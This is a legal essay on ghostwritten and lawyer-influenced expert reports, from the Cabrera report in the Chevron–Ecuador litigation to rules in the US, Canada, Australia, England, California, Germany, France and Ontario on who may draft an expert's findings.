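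Kaplan's count may have been too favourable to the defence. In the arbitration, Chevron's experts said Cabrera had based his clean-up costs on his table of pits, which suggests that he did price the soil clean-up in some form.

Chevron's claim about punitive damages also failed. The court's award was fairly close to the $8.31 billion Cabrera had proposed for "unjust enrichment", but the reasoning was different. Cabrera based his figure on the money Texaco had supposedly saved by not using adequate environmental controls, while the court doubled the other damages.

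These failures make the rest of Kaplan's analysis more credible because they show that he checked each of Chevron's claims and did not assume that everything in the judgment came from Cabrera just because the largest figure did.

### How much of the judgment depended on the report

The pit, water and Barnthouse awards total $5.75 billion, about two thirds of the $8.646 billion in non-punitive damages. Kaplan wrote that reliance on Barnthouse alone would not have been enough to invalidate the judgment, since $200 million was "a tiny drop in a very large bucket". This implies that the size of the tainted part matters, although he did not say how large it must be.

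If the Cabrera report had been the only thing wrong with the case, a court could have cancelled those three awards, ordered a new expert to count the pits, and left the other $2.9 billion to the normal appeal process. The American courts and the arbitrators did not need to consider this narrower remedy because they also found that Zambrano had not written the judgment.

### Who wrote the judgment

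Zambrano testified in New York that he had written all 188 single-spaced pages himself, with help only from an 18-year-old typist. He said he had dictated the whole text to her without ever showing her a document. Kaplan did not believe him. As the Second Circuit noted, the text contains long strings of sample codes full of dashes and brackets, which few people would choose to dictate. The text also cites French, British, Australian and American legal authorities, which Zambrano said the typist had found on the internet.

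The best evidence about who wrote the judgment is the text copied into it. Robert Leonard, a forensic linguist working for Chevron, found at least 32 matches between the judgment and six internal documents from the plaintiffs' team. Another Chevron expert, Patrick Juola, broke those documents into groups of five words and searched the court record for them. He concluded that the plaintiffs had never filed any of the six. A team of bilingual reviewers then compared the documents with much of the record by hand. Kaplan accepted all this evidence.

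The defendants' expert on Ecuadorian law suggested an innocent explanation, saying that people sometimes send documents to the judge anonymously in prominent cases. Zambrano agreed that papers occasionally appeared at his office door, but he also testified that he discarded anything that differed from the official record. By his account, then, the unfiled documents could not have entered the judgment this way. Kaplan found that even if they had, a judge's use of them would have been improper under Ecuadorian law.

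The evidence of bribery is less direct and came largely from Alberto Guerra, an earlier judge in the case who had lost his post for misconduct in 2008. Guerra testified that the plaintiffs' side had agreed to pay him $1,000 a month to draft Zambrano's orders in their favour. Bank records showed several payments of $1,000 into his account, and an employee of Selva Viva, a company on the plaintiffs' side, apparently signed two of the deposit slips.

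Those deposits support Guerra's account of the earlier orders. They are much weaker evidence for Kaplan's further finding that the plaintiffs bribed Zambrano to sign a judgment they had written. The arbitrators found that this second bribe was a promise of money from the eventual proceeds, and such a promise would leave no bank deposit.

Ecuador denied in the arbitration that Fajardo had ghostwritten anything for Zambrano, but the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal reached the same conclusion as Kaplan. It found that material parts of the judgment drew on eight unfiled documents. It also heard from another linguist, Gerald McMenamin, who compared the judgment with 36 of Zambrano's other writings. In those writings, Zambrano put a point after the first digit of a year, as in 2.010, about 80% of the time. In the judgment, the point appears only once in 224 opportunities. Ecuador's lawyers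 did not cross-examine McMenamin. The arbitrators gave his evidence some weight without treating it as conclusive.

They admitted that the account of how the judgment was written was incomplete, and that the missing evidence was probably in Ecuador if it still existed, but they considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming. Their assessment is difficult to dispute on the copying. The evidence for the promised bribe depends more on inference and on compromised witnesses, though a bribe would explain why a judge signed somebody else's text.

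No Ecuadorian court set the judgment aside. An appeal court upheld it in January 2012, and the country's highest ordinary court removed the punitive damages in November 2013, leaving $8.646 billion. Both courts said they lacked jurisdiction to decide the fraud allegations but preserved the parties' right to pursue them elsewhere. The Constitutional Court dismissed Chevron's final challenge in June 2018.

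### The American injunction and trust

Kaplan made two main orders in March 2014. He issued an injunction barring Donziger, his firm and two of the Ecuadorian plaintiffs from enforcing the judgment in any American court. He also imposed a constructive trust on any property traceable to the judgment that they receive anywhere in the world, which means they hold it for Chevron's benefit. He based the orders against Donziger on federal racketeering law and New York common law, and those against the two plaintiffs on New York law alone.

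Kaplan's orders were narrower than what Chevron had originally requested, which was damages and a worldwide ban on enforcement. They bound particular people and left the Ecuadorian judgment in place, so Chevron still had to fight attempts to have it recognised or enforced in Argentina, Brazil and Canada. The Second Circuit upheld the orders in 2016 partly because they did not disturb the judgment. It also noted that the Ecuadorian appeal courts had declined to decide the fraud allegations.

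The report was part of the case for these orders, because Kaplan's findings of fraud cover the deception over Cabrera as well as the bribery and the writing of the judgment. But Kaplan granted the relief in response to all this conduct together, so it would be a stretch to cite the case as proof that a ghostwritten expert report alone justifies an injunction and a worldwide trust.

### What the arbitrators ordered

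Chevron and a former Texaco subsidiary in Ecuador began the treaty arbitration in 2009 against the Ecuadorian state, not the plaintiffs or their lawyers. The companies accused the state of denial of justice, a failure by a country's courts so serious that it violates international law, and argued that the Cabrera fraud was a separate denial of justice.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal found in August 2018 that Ecuador had committed a denial of justice, but it did not accept that framing. It treated the Cabrera fraud as a related part of Zambrano's misconduct over the judgment. It held that Ecuador was not responsible for the corrupt practices of the plaintiffs' lawyers, but was liable because one of its judges had acted corruptly and its higher courts and prosecutors had failed to correct this.

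The arbitrators called the use of Cabrera's report "highly significant and material" to the damages, and rejected Ecuador's suggestion that the court had relied on it only "in some small fashion". They condemned the report, but based Ecuador's liability for denial of justice on the judge's corruption. If an honest judge had unknowingly accepted the same report, Chevron would have had a much weaker claim against the state, though it might still have had one if the higher courts had learned of the fraud and refused to act.

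The arbitrators decided they had no power to annul the judgment, because annulment was a matter for Ecuadorian law. They ordered Ecuador to use whatever means it chose to make the judgment unenforceable, and to stop the plaintiffs and their backers from enforcing it. They also declared that no country that knew about the denial of justice should recognise or enforce any part of the judgment.

The arbitrators also found a breach unrelated to ghostwriting. Ecuador had released Texaco's side from collective environmental claims in a 1995 settlement, but the Lago Agrio judgment decided a claim of that kind. Individual residents could still sue over harm to themselves. In a postscript outside their formal reasons, the arbitrators regretted that the parties had not settled such claims long before, and noted that people with real claims were likely to receive nothing after 25 years of litigation.

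### Damages and the attempt to collect them

Seven years later, Ecuador had still not made the judgment unenforceable, and the arbitrators ordered it to do so again in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fourth Partial Award on Track III* (2025). They also awarded Chevron $180.4 million for legal costs, out of $793.9 million claimed, plus about $40 million in interest. They refused to order Ecuador to cover the company's future losses from enforcement attempts.

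The award compensates Chevron only for the consequences of the judgment's recognition and enforcement, so legal costs are covered only from 14 February 2011, the day Zambrano issued the judgment. This excludes much of what Chevron spent exposing the Cabrera report. For example, compensation for the case against Stratus covers only costs from 14 February 2011 to 31 January 2013, but the Denver court had granted Chevron's request almost a year before that period began. Chevron claimed $62.4 million for all its American evidence cases and was awarded about $8.7 million, though the cut-off date was only one of several reasons for the reductions.

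Ecuador then complained that it could not reproduce the total from the arbitrators' stated method. The arbitrators found that, when using the damages spreadsheet, they had entered some end dates for the American evidence cases incorrectly and had forgotten to deduct spending on public relations, government relations and other work unrelated to Chevron's defence. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Respondent's Request for Correction and Interpretation* (2026), issued on 5 February, a majority reduced the award to $175.7 million plus $39.4 million in interest, with the third arbitrator dissenting.

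Letters Blogatory reported that Chevron called the November award a victory for the rule of law, while Ecuador's government stressed how little of the claim had succeeded. The campaign group Amazon Watch said it was asking an Ecuadorian judge to seize the money due to Chevron, apparently to redirect it to the original plaintiffs.

Chevron's *Petition to Recognize Arbitration Award* (2026), dated 17 July, asks the federal court in Washington, D.C. to enforce the corrected award, worth more than $215 million before further interest. Any money Chevron collects on the award will come from the Ecuadorian state, not from the people who wrote, commissioned or signed the Cabrera report.

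## When lawyers write or steer an expert's report

Donziger argued that Cabrera was closer to a party expert than to a neutral one. That argument would not have helped him much, because courts also limit how much of its own expert's report a party may write. Nobody expects party experts to be neutral, but judges have had to decide in some detail how much lawyers can help with a report before the expert can no longer be said to have written it.

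English judges start from Whitehouse v Jordan, a medical negligence case decided by the House of Lords in December 1980. Lord Wilberforce said that an expert's evidence should be independent work and should look like it, and that the demands of litigation should affect neither its form nor its content. Another judge made this the first duty of an expert witness in The Ikarian Reefer (1993), and Fontaine (2022) still quoted it as the standard in *Patricia Andrews and Ors v Kronospan Limited*. Courts rarely read "form" so literally that a lawyer could not even suggest a clearer heading.

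The US rule is worded just as strictly, requiring that a report be "prepared and signed by the witness", but under its official notes lawyers may help, and experts may need them to. American judges therefore have to decide how much help is too much.

### Two American exclusions

In Numatics v. Balluff, Numatics accused Balluff of infringing its patent on a system for controlling industrial valves. Balluff argued that the patent was invalid because the invention was obvious, and offered the opinion of Michael Justice, who ran a networking equipment company. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Parties' Motions to Exclude Certain Expert Witness Testimony* (2014) describes how his 64-page report came about.

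Balluff's lawyer, Ann Schoen, wrote the first draft, as she eventually acknowledged when the judge questioned her. By Balluff's account, Justice then spent about eight hours reviewing it with the lawyers. He made what he called "fairly minor" changes, and testified that if he had written the report himself, it would have been about five pages long. He spent less than 30 hours on the whole case, nearly half of it at the lawyers' office or travelling there, and went through 2,600 pages of testimony in two or three hours. The report repeatedly called the patent claims obvious, but Justice admitted that he didn't know what obviousness means in patent law.

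The report's text was even more damaging. One section matched, down to the diagrams and punctuation, a document in which Balluff's lawyers had already set out their case against the patent. Where the lawyers had written "Balluff understands", the report had "I understand".

Judge David Lawson asked whether the lawyers had done so much that Justice could not really have prepared the report himself. Numatics had asked Lawson to strike two sections, but he barred Justice from testifying at all. Exclusion is the normal result under the federal rules, unless the party at fault shows that the breach was harmless or substantially justified. Lawson wrote that courts never allow outright ghostwriting. But he also excluded Justice because Justice could not apply the facts to a legal concept he didn't understand. The case therefore does not quite prove that the lawyers' authorship alone was enough to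 exclude him.

In *Fox v. Makin*, Gregory Fox, a parent, challenged Maine's vaccination requirements for schoolchildren. His expert was a family doctor, Stephen Paulding, whose report stated that new pupils, who had 90 days' grace to get vaccinated, posed the same risk over that time as unvaccinated pupils with religious objections. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion to Exclude Expert Testimony of Dr. Stephen Paulding* (2025), Paulding confirmed to a lawyer for the state in his deposition that Fox's former lawyer, Stephen Whiting, had drafted the report. Whiting had also supplied all seventeen medical articles Paulding relied on. Paulding had not looked at all of them in detail, and thought they were just evidence that people disagreed about vaccination. The state's lawyers also pointed out that the report closely followed Fox's complaint.

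Judge John Woodcock excluded Paulding's testimony because he had not substantially participated in preparing the report. Woodcock adopted the reasoning of Manning v. Crockett (1999), in which the judge held that reading and signing somebody else's draft does not count as preparing a report. Fox objected that the state had raised the point too late, but Paulding had revealed who wrote the report only eleven days before the deadline for gathering evidence.

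Paulding seems to have sincerely believed the opinion he signed. He called it common sense, and he might well have written much the same thing unaided. The state had also argued that he had no reliable method, but Woodcock decided the motion on authorship. An American federal court can therefore exclude a sincere expert's testimony because a lawyer wrote the report.

Both cases were easy to decide because the experts admitted what had happened. Lawson cited a similar 2014 case from Kentucky, in which the expert met the lawyers for 60 to 90 minutes, printed their draft on his own letterhead and signed it. He said that 90% of the draft had stayed the same and could not identify anything that had changed. The judge refused to let him testify.

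Other judges have been more lenient. In Crowley v. Chait (2004), a federal judge in New Jersey declined to exclude a report because the expert claimed to have contributed a lot to it. Akin Gump's *Attorneys Can Assist in Drafting Expert Reports, But Experts Must Substantially Participate* (2017) describes a ruling that depended on whether "the substance of the opinions is from the expert". Weintraub's *District Court Considers Acceptable Limits to Attorney Participation* covers a case in which one side complained that the other side's lawyers had drafted an opinion for their expert to sign. The judge thought the lawyers had "toed the line" of what was permissible.

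When lawyers admit to some of the drafting, it is often the expert who says whose opinion the report contains, and an expert who signed a ghostwritten report has a strong reason to exaggerate their own contribution. Time records and earlier drafts are much better evidence. So is a comparison of the report with the party's other documents, as it was with the court judgment in Ecuador.

### Why two appeal courts accepted lawyers' help

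Trial judges in Canada and Australia tried to set stricter limits, and appeal courts overruled both of them.

In the Canadian case, Blake Moore claimed that his surgeon, Tajedin Getahun, had put Moore's broken wrist in a full cast and so caused compartment syndrome, a build-up of pressure that permanently damaged the muscles. The surgeon's lawyer had discussed a draft report with a medical expert in a 90-minute conference call. The trial judge said that lawyers should stop reviewing drafts with experts, and that experts should disclose in writing every change a lawyer had prompted.

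The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Moore v. Getahun* (2015) rejected both ideas. The judges thought experts need lawyers' help with their reports. A doctor may not know that civil courts require less than scientific certainty, or may stray into questions for the judge. A lawyer who sees the draft can explain these things, check that the report deals with the right issues and ask for wording that a judge can follow.

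The Ontario judges also held that an opponent may not demand drafts or notes of conversations between lawyer and expert without a factual basis for reasonably suspecting improper influence, and that a long conference call was not enough. The surgeon still lost the appeal. Even Moore's lawyers agreed that the trial judge had been wrong, but the appeal court found that her errors had not affected the result. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal (McCague Borlack, *Ontario Court of Appeal releases decision*, 2015).

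Moore concerned only comments on a draft, but in the Australian case the lawyers had written the draft themselves. New Aim, an online retailer, accused a former executive, Jack Leung, of giving its Chinese suppliers' contact details to a competitor. New Aim's expert was Lindy Chen, whose company, ChinaDirect, finds suppliers in China. The first 55 paragraphs of her report described her career and how her company works. Only the last five gave opinions, mainly that businesses treat a list of reliable suppliers as confidential and valuable.

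Chen signed the report on 8 March 2022, one day after the date on the lawyers' letter telling her what to address. In cross-examination, the other side asked how she could have written it so fast. Her answers were confusing, but she eventually agreed that the report was a collaboration and that the lawyers had chosen the words of paragraph 58, on the confidentiality of supplier lists. She insisted that it was still her opinion. One sentence in the paragraph closely resembled one in the statement of Mr Huang, another witness for New Aim, and the trial judge inferred that the same lawyers had written both.

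The judge could not tell who had written which parts. He held that lawyers who draft an expert's report must disclose that they did so. He called the way the lawyers had prepared this report misleading and rejected all of it, including the factual parts.

In *New Aim Pty Ltd v Leung* (2023), five appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed with the trial judge. They found from the emails that two weeks before the report, Chen had sent the lawyers a biography and a "script" on ChinaDirect's buying process, apparently compiled from notes for her conference talks. The lawyers had clearly used these to write the first 55 paragraphs, but the trial judge had not mentioned the similarity between her documents and the report. The appeal judges also thought he had read too much into the dates, since lawyers often finalise their written questions just before an expert finishes the report.

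The appeal judges said that doctors, valuers and accountants would ordinarily write their own reports, but that a lawyer might need to draft the report if, for example, the expert has physical or language difficulties. The lawyer must then work from what the expert has told them and must not suggest what the evidence should be. The judges thought that disclosing the lawyers' role might be desirable but found no legal duty to disclose it. Whether there is an ethical duty depends on the circumstances. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Guidance on briefing expert witnesses* (2023) notes that the court avoided setting fixed rules.

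Leung's side argued that Chen's evidence made no difference because Huang had said much the same. The judges rejected this because Chen was independent of New Aim and Huang was not. They sent the case back for a retrial, partly because the trial judge had also made a mistake about whether the contact details were confidential.

The Australian appeal judges were in effect asking where the content came from. Most of the content of Chen's report came from her, and the lawyers turned it into paragraphs. Balluff's lawyers supplied the content of Justice's report, and he put his name to it. The source of the content seems to be a better test of whose opinion a report contains than who typed the most words. On the available evidence, Whiting's work for Paulding would fail that test too.

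The test works only if someone can trace the content. The first 55 paragraphs of Chen's report could be compared with another document, but the evidence for the origin of paragraph 58 was mostly Chen's own word, because she and the lawyers had discussed the drafts in video calls. The appeal judges thought there was substantial material to suggest that the opinions also came from her. They may be right, but this is the weaker half of their reasoning, and the five paragraphs of opinion were where New Aim most needed an independent expert.

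Both appeal courts accepted lawyers' help partly because banning it would make reports slower, more expensive and harder to follow. They also trusted other safeguards. Lerners' *Ontario Court of Appeal ruling on expert witnesses 'provides much needed clarity'* points out that the judges in Moore relied on lawyers' ethical duties and on cross-examination to keep experts objective. Cross-examination partly worked in New Aim. The lawyers had twice refused to hand over their correspondence with Chen, saying it was privileged. Leung's side saw it only after Chen admitted under questioning that she had received emails about changes.

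An opponent who never gets to question the expert is much worse off under the Ontario rule, because they need grounds for suspicion before they can see the drafts, and those grounds would often be in the drafts themselves.

### Secret technical help in England

In Dana v Freudenberg, Freudenberg lost the use of its experts because it had secret contact with them while they prepared their reports. Freudenberg supplied seals for rear axles that Dana assembled for Jaguar Land Rover. Many axles failed under warranty, and Dana sued for £11.2 million, according to Fenwick Elliott's *Dana UK Axle Ltd v Freudenberg FST GmbH*. Freudenberg hired three technical experts and served their reports late.

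Dana was willing to overlook the delay if Freudenberg fixed the reports. Chambers' *Expert evidence struck out in the name of justice* explains that the experts had not identified the documents they relied on or listed what Freudenberg and its solicitor had given them. The court allowed the late reports on conditions that the experts then failed to meet. Partway through the trial in 2021, Dana learned that Freudenberg had been giving the experts technical input at every stage.

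Mrs Justice Joanna Smith excluded all the technical experts' evidence. According to Hausfeld's *Parties beware*, she found "serious and unexplained" breaches of both the court's order and the general rules on experts. She added that the breaches of the general rules alone would have been enough to exclude the evidence.

Sending a party expert technical information is normally legitimate, and often essential. It was so damaging here because it was done secretly, so Dana could not ask what Freudenberg's people had told the experts or how that had affected the analysis. The borrowed roof photographs in France raised the same problem, which can arise no matter who writes the final text.

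### Lawyers and the experts' joint statement

English courts are stricter about joint statements. When each side has its own expert, the judge can order the two experts to discuss the case and write down where they agree and disagree. The parties and their lawyers normally may not attend the discussion, and the experts do not need their clients' permission to sign the statement. A guide for the Technology and Construction Court, which handles many technical disputes, also bars lawyers from negotiating or drafting the statement. Lawyers may suggest a change only in exceptional circumstances, when they seriously fear that the statement could mislead the court, and they must raise the problem with both experts.

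In BDW v Integral (2018), a geotechnical engineer admitted in cross-examination that he had sent his client's solicitors a draft joint statement and made some changes after hearing back from them. The judge called this "a serious transgression" but imposed no sanction. The engineer had not known the rule, and the judge saw no sign that he had significantly changed the substance of his opinion.

The solicitors in Andrews v Kronospan went much further. Their clients, 159 residents of Chirk in Wales, were suing over dust, noise and smells from a wood-processing plant. The residents' dust expert, Nigel Gibson, was supposed to agree a joint statement with the company's expert, Hugh Datson. Fontaine found that Gibson had repeatedly sent his drafts to the residents' solicitors over several weeks in early summer 2021 and again that November, without Datson or the company's lawyers knowing.

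The solicitors made 68 comments on the drafts. Most were about typing errors and formatting, but the residents conceded that at least 16 were about substance. In one email, a solicitor went through points that Gibson wanted ready for cross-examination. She suggested mentioning why residents often did not complain about the dust, and asked him to "unpick" five points that Datson had made. Gibson also told the solicitors what Datson had said in their discussions.

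The residents' lawyers admitted a serious transgression but asked the court not to remove Gibson. He had worked on the case for more than three years, and they warned that losing him could be disastrous for the residents. Fontaine thought the conduct was less extreme than in Dana but worse than in BDW, which involved only one exchange with the solicitors. In March 2022 she revoked the residents' permission to rely on Gibson, whose fees had by then passed £250,000, according to Crown Office Chambers' *A cautionary tale* (2022). Addleshaw Goddard reported that the court no longer had confidence in him.

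The joint statement is supposed to contain what two specialists think after talking to each other without the lawyers, whereas the judge already expects Gibson's own report to reflect one side's case to some extent. Datson was negotiating with Gibson in good faith and didn't know that the residents' solicitors were reading the drafts and suggesting answers. This makes the result less harsh than it can look beside Moore and New Aim, since 16 comments on a draft is less than Chen's lawyers did.

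### One-sided contact with a single joint expert

The rule is even stricter for a single joint expert, who serves both sides. In Peet v Mid Kent Healthcare NHS Trust (2001), the Court of Appeal held that one side may not hold a conference with a single joint expert without the other side present, unless that other side has agreed in writing. A private meeting without that agreement breaches the rule, so an opponent doesn't have to prove that the lawyers wrote anything or changed the expert's mind.

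English courts therefore already allow lawyers less private contact with an expert as the expert's role becomes more neutral. Lawyers may discuss a party expert's report with that expert. They may comment on a joint statement only in rare cases, and must do so openly. They may not meet a single joint expert alone without consent. Courts that borrow the American, Canadian or Australian tests for neutral experts should apply the same reasoning.

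### Which tests should be stricter for a neutral

The American requirement of substantial participation is too weak for neutral experts. Suppose a court's engineer writes half of a report on a leaking roof and the owner's consultant writes the other half. The engineer's share would meet the requirement, but the judge would take the consultant's half for neutral analysis, and that half may cover who caused the leak. The court should instead ask whether an interested party wrote any of the findings or conclusions. Some statutes in effect apply this test by requiring the neutral expert to write the report personally.

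The New Aim approach should not apply to neutral experts either, at least when a party's lawyer drafts the report. Even if every idea comes from the expert, the drafter controls the order, the emphasis and the omissions, and readers of a neutral's report make no allowance for a slant. If a neutral has trouble writing in the court's language, the court can find a translator or an assistant with no stake in the case.

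The biggest change should be to disclosure. Ontario protects drafts and notes until there is reason for suspicion, and Australia imposes no general legal duty to reveal a lawyer's drafting. Both rules give a party some room to prepare its case in private with its own expert. A neutral expert is not part of either side's preparation, so that reason for privacy does not apply. The neutral should disclose all contact with the parties, including oral comments, even if the other side has no reason for suspicion.

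Cross-examination is also a weaker safeguard with neutral experts, because lawyers question them much less often. Justice, Paulding, Chen and the engineer in BDW all revealed the lawyers' role under questioning. A test that relies on such admissions would miss many ghostwritten reports.

Neutral experts need some of the same help as other experts. A court-appointed toxicologist may confuse scientific certainty with legal proof, or write pages that non-specialists can't understand. But the judge can explain the legal standard, and either side can point out unclear passages in a message sent to everyone. This takes some time, though probably less than replacing the expert later.

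The argument for strictness is weaker for automatic exclusion. When a court excludes a party expert, the loss usually falls on the side that broke the rules. Freudenberg lost its own experts, and so did the residents of Chirk. A neutral's report belongs to both sides, so excluding it may hurt an innocent party who was relying on it. If exclusion were automatic and final, a party that expected a bad report could secretly contact the expert to try to get the report excluded. When courts exclude a neutral's report, they should usually appoint a new expert and make the party responsible pay for the work.

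A neutral who makes an honest mistake, like the engineer in BDW, should probably not be punished. The honesty of the mistake is a much weaker reason to keep the report, because the expert may still have adopted one side's wording on the question that decides the case.

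## Laws that require the neutral expert to write the report personally

California requires the doctors who evaluate injured workers to write their own reports and has detailed rules on who may help. Germany and France have shorter rules for court experts of all kinds. In Ontario, a judge derived a similar duty from a single sentence in the rules of procedure.

### California's medical evaluators

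When a California worker and the employer's insurer disagree about an injury, a doctor called a qualified medical evaluator examines the worker and writes a report. The California Court of Appeal's *Alvarez v. WCAB* (2010) describes how the two sides choose the doctor. They first try to agree on someone. If they can't, the state gives them three names, each side may strike one, and the remaining doctor does the evaluation.

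According to the text on FindLaw, a legal website, section 4628 of the state's Labor Code allows only the doctor who signs the report to examine the worker, take the full history, review and summarise earlier medical records, or draft the conclusions. Others may do clerical work and routine nursing tasks such as taking blood pressure.

The one exception is that someone else may make a first outline of the history or excerpt the records, as long as the doctor reviews all of it and makes any further inquiries the case needs. The exception does not cover the conclusions.

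The report must give the name and qualifications of everyone who did more than clerical work on it. It must confirm that the signing doctor carried out the evaluation, and state when and where. The doctor declares under penalty of perjury that the contents are true to the best of their knowledge and belief. For information from other people, the doctor declares that the report describes it accurately and that, except as noted in the report, the doctor believes it.

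Any breach of section 4628 makes the report inadmissible and cancels the fee. A doctor who knowingly breaks the rules also risks a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, contempt proceedings and suspension or removal as an evaluator. The legislature last amended the section in 2003, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database.

A California judge must exclude a report if someone other than the doctor drafted its conclusions. The state treats most other faults in these reports far more leniently. A state rule published by the California Department of Industrial Relations lists what a report should contain, including the reasons for the doctor's opinion. Leaving something out normally affects only the report's weight, so a judge can admit a report that gives no reasons.

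### How strictly California applies the rule

Manuel Gurrola Martinez injured his right arm and shoulder while working for a wallboard company in March 2022. Dr Lorenzo Hughes evaluated him and wrote six reports. After deposing Hughes in February 2025, the insurer asked for a new evaluator because an outside firm, Doctus, had summarised the medical records. The judge agreed that the reports should be thrown out. Gurrola Martinez objected that the delay would cause him irreparable harm.

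In *Manuel Gurrola Martinez ADJ16350553* (August 2025), the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board thought the judge was very likely right about section 4628. It still cancelled the judge's decision because nobody had warned Hughes that he might lose all six of his reports and his pay for them. The board sent the case back to the judge nearly three and a half years after the accident.

In *Felicia Sonnier ADJ10793298* (2021), the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board overruled the judge and struck out the reports of an evaluator who had not disclosed that other people had summarised the records. The board said that section 4628 is "a strict liability statute", so it does not matter whether the breach made the reports less reliable.

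Some faults are curable all the same. Before refusing a report, a judge must notify the doctor and the parties of the problem, and may give the doctor a reasonable time to fix it. The Gurrola Martinez decision cites these examples:

| Fault | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No sworn declaration | Love (1997) | Amended report cured it |
| No source for actuarial data | Webster (1998) | Later report cured it |
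| No summary of the medical records | Thompson (2003) | Supplementary report cured it |
| Unlicensed technician took the X-rays | Scheffield (1999) | Reports inadmissible |
| Undisclosed helpers summarised the records | Sonnier (2021) | Reports inadmissible |

An incurable fault can have large consequences. In *Scheffield Medical Group, Inc*, the California Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that excluded all the medical reports dated after 16 January 1991.

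In general, doctors can add missing information later but can't change who did the work. Sonnier fits this pattern less well, since a doctor could reread the records and name the helpers in a second report. Perhaps the difference is that both sides had already relied on a stranger's reading of the records without knowing it.

Using a summariser does not automatically break the law. In the Workers' Compensation Appeals Board's *Annette McDonnell ADJ11796055 ADJ15391752* (2024), the evaluator testified that he checked the record review against the history with the patient and personally made all necessary changes before issuing the final report. The board found that he had complied.

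None of these doctors appears to have let the insurer or the worker write anything. Section 4628 applies no matter who helped the doctor, so a party that suspects ghostwriting only has to prove that someone else did the doctor's work. It doesn't have to trace the text to an interested party, which took Chevron years of litigation. The drawback is that a doctor who pays a neutral firm to summarise records can lose as much as one who signs the insurer's draft.

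The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Quality Assurance Checklist* suggests that section 4628 also calls for disclosure of any artificial intelligence used to prepare the report, at least by naming the program. A 2025 law, described in the department's *2025 Legislative Session* (2025), requires officials to produce a template for these reports, with regulations due by 1 January 2027. A template with a space for helpers' names would make omissions easier to spot, but it might also make honest reports look more alike, which would make copied text harder to recognise.

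### Private contact with the evaluator

Evaluators who write every word themselves may still have heard one side's version in private. Section 4062.3 of the Labor Code is meant to prevent this. A party must show records to the other side 20 days before giving them to an evaluator from a state panel. If the other side objects to non-medical records within 10 days, the evaluator doesn't get them. The parties must communicate with the evaluator in writing and send each other copies. The evaluator must list everything received, reviewed and relied on.

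The parties may not communicate privately with the evaluator, except for what the worker says during the examination or at the evaluator's request in connection with it. If a party breaks the rule, the other side may keep the existing evaluator or get a new one. The offender must pay the costs of the breach, including the cost of the evaluation, and can face contempt proceedings.

The Alvarez case concerned how minor a contact can be and still count. Maria Parades, a waitress, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2005, and her widower, Carlos Alvarez, claimed that her work had caused her death. At a deposition in December 2008, the evaluator, Dr Donald Miller, could not say where some of his information came from. He had summarised 635 pages of records from the insurer's side, and agreed to identify those records more precisely.

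The next day Miller phoned the insurer's lawyer to say he couldn't find the records and needed another copy. She testified that she told him not to call her directly and ended the call in under a minute. She wrote to Alvarez's lawyer about it the same day.

The compensation judge and the appeals board saw nothing wrong, because Miller had started the conversation and it was only about administrative matters. The California Court of Appeal rejected both reasons because the statute contained no such exceptions. The court also thought doctors were less able than judges or arbitrators to tell procedural matters from the merits of a case. Alvarez did not have to prove that the call had harmed him. The court pointed out that it can be hard to prove what people said in a private conversation and what effect it had.

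The judges made an exception for trivial contacts, such as a greeting or a remark about the traffic. Miller's call was very short, but it concerned the records he had just failed to identify under questioning. The judges sent the case back for the board to decide whether the call was trivial enough to qualify.

The current statute has an exception for routine matters such as scheduling and sending records. This exception covers contact with a doctor's staff or with an evaluator both sides agreed on. Miller came from a state panel and made the call himself, so the exception probably would not have applied.

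CompFox's *Anna Medel vs Employment Development Department* summarises a case in which the board applied the remedy. It let the worker have a new panel because the employer's side had sent the evaluator something without giving it to her 20 days before the evaluation. The state regulations in Justia's *California Code of Regulations* require an official called the medical director to provide a new panel if the wronged party wants one.

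A party with a right to choose has a reason to wait and see how the report turns out. The Workers' Compensation Appeals Board's *Sandab Suon vs. California Dairies* (2018) limits this by requiring the wronged party to ask for a new evaluator within a reasonable time of discovering the contact. In that case, an insurer's lawyer sent a psychiatrist's report to the doctor evaluating a machine operator's heart disease. The doctor read it and did not change his opinion. The judge ordered a new evaluator anyway, but the board sent the case back because it was unclear whether the worker's lawyer had received a copy of the letter.

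### Germany and France

Section 407a of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure forbids court experts to pass their assignment to someone else. Experts who use another person's help must name that person and state how much of the work that person did, unless the help was minor. For example, an expert must name an assistant who drafts the findings, but not one who only labels soil samples.

If the helper worked for one of the parties, the other side could also challenge the expert for bias under section 406. It would only need to show good reason to doubt the expert's impartiality, not prove actual bias. After a successful challenge, section 412 lets the court appoint a new expert.

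Under section 8a of Germany's Judicial Remuneration and Compensation Act, experts who are at fault for breaching their duty to write the report personally are paid only for work the court can still use. The same applies to experts who deliberately or through gross negligence give a party grounds to challenge them for bias. Any work the court takes into account counts as usable, so these experts can still be paid for a report if the court uses it.

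Article 233 of the French Code of Civil Procedure likewise requires court experts to do the work personally, because the judge chose them for their qualifications. They may use assistants under their own control and must name them in the report. A breach does not automatically annul the report. Under article 175, the general rules on defective procedural acts apply to such complaints, and article 114 normally requires a party alleging a formal defect to prove that it caused them harm.

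A party who never received the preliminary report can easily prove harm, as in the 2014 French case. Harm is harder to prove in the case of the borrowed roof photographs, because the other side could read the final report and argue against it.

### Ontario's condition against ghostwriting

In October 2014 a car driven by Jamie Macari hit Slava Kushnir in a shopping-mall car park. Kushnir sued, and Macari's lawyers arranged for an orthopaedic surgeon and a neuropsychologist to examine her. Ontario lawyers call these independent medical examinations, but the defence chooses the doctors, who are therefore closer to party experts than to California's evaluators. Still, the claimant has to let them examine her and read her medical records, which is a reason to hold them to a stricter standard.

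Kushnir refused to attend unless the doctors agreed to write their own reports. According to *Courts Wary of “Ghostwritten” Expert Reports* (Rosen and Sunshine, 2018), the defence was offended by the suggestion of improper conduct and argued that the existing rules on experts were enough.

Ontario's Rule 33.06 requires the examining practitioner to "prepare a written report". In Kushnir v. Macari (2017), Justice Helen MacLeod-Beliveau ordered Kushnir to be medically examined but imposed conditions on the doctors. Lerners' *“Ghost Writing” in Expert Reports* (2018) explains that she interpreted the rule to mean that the named author must write the whole report, so the staff of the agency that supplies the doctor may not write any part of it.

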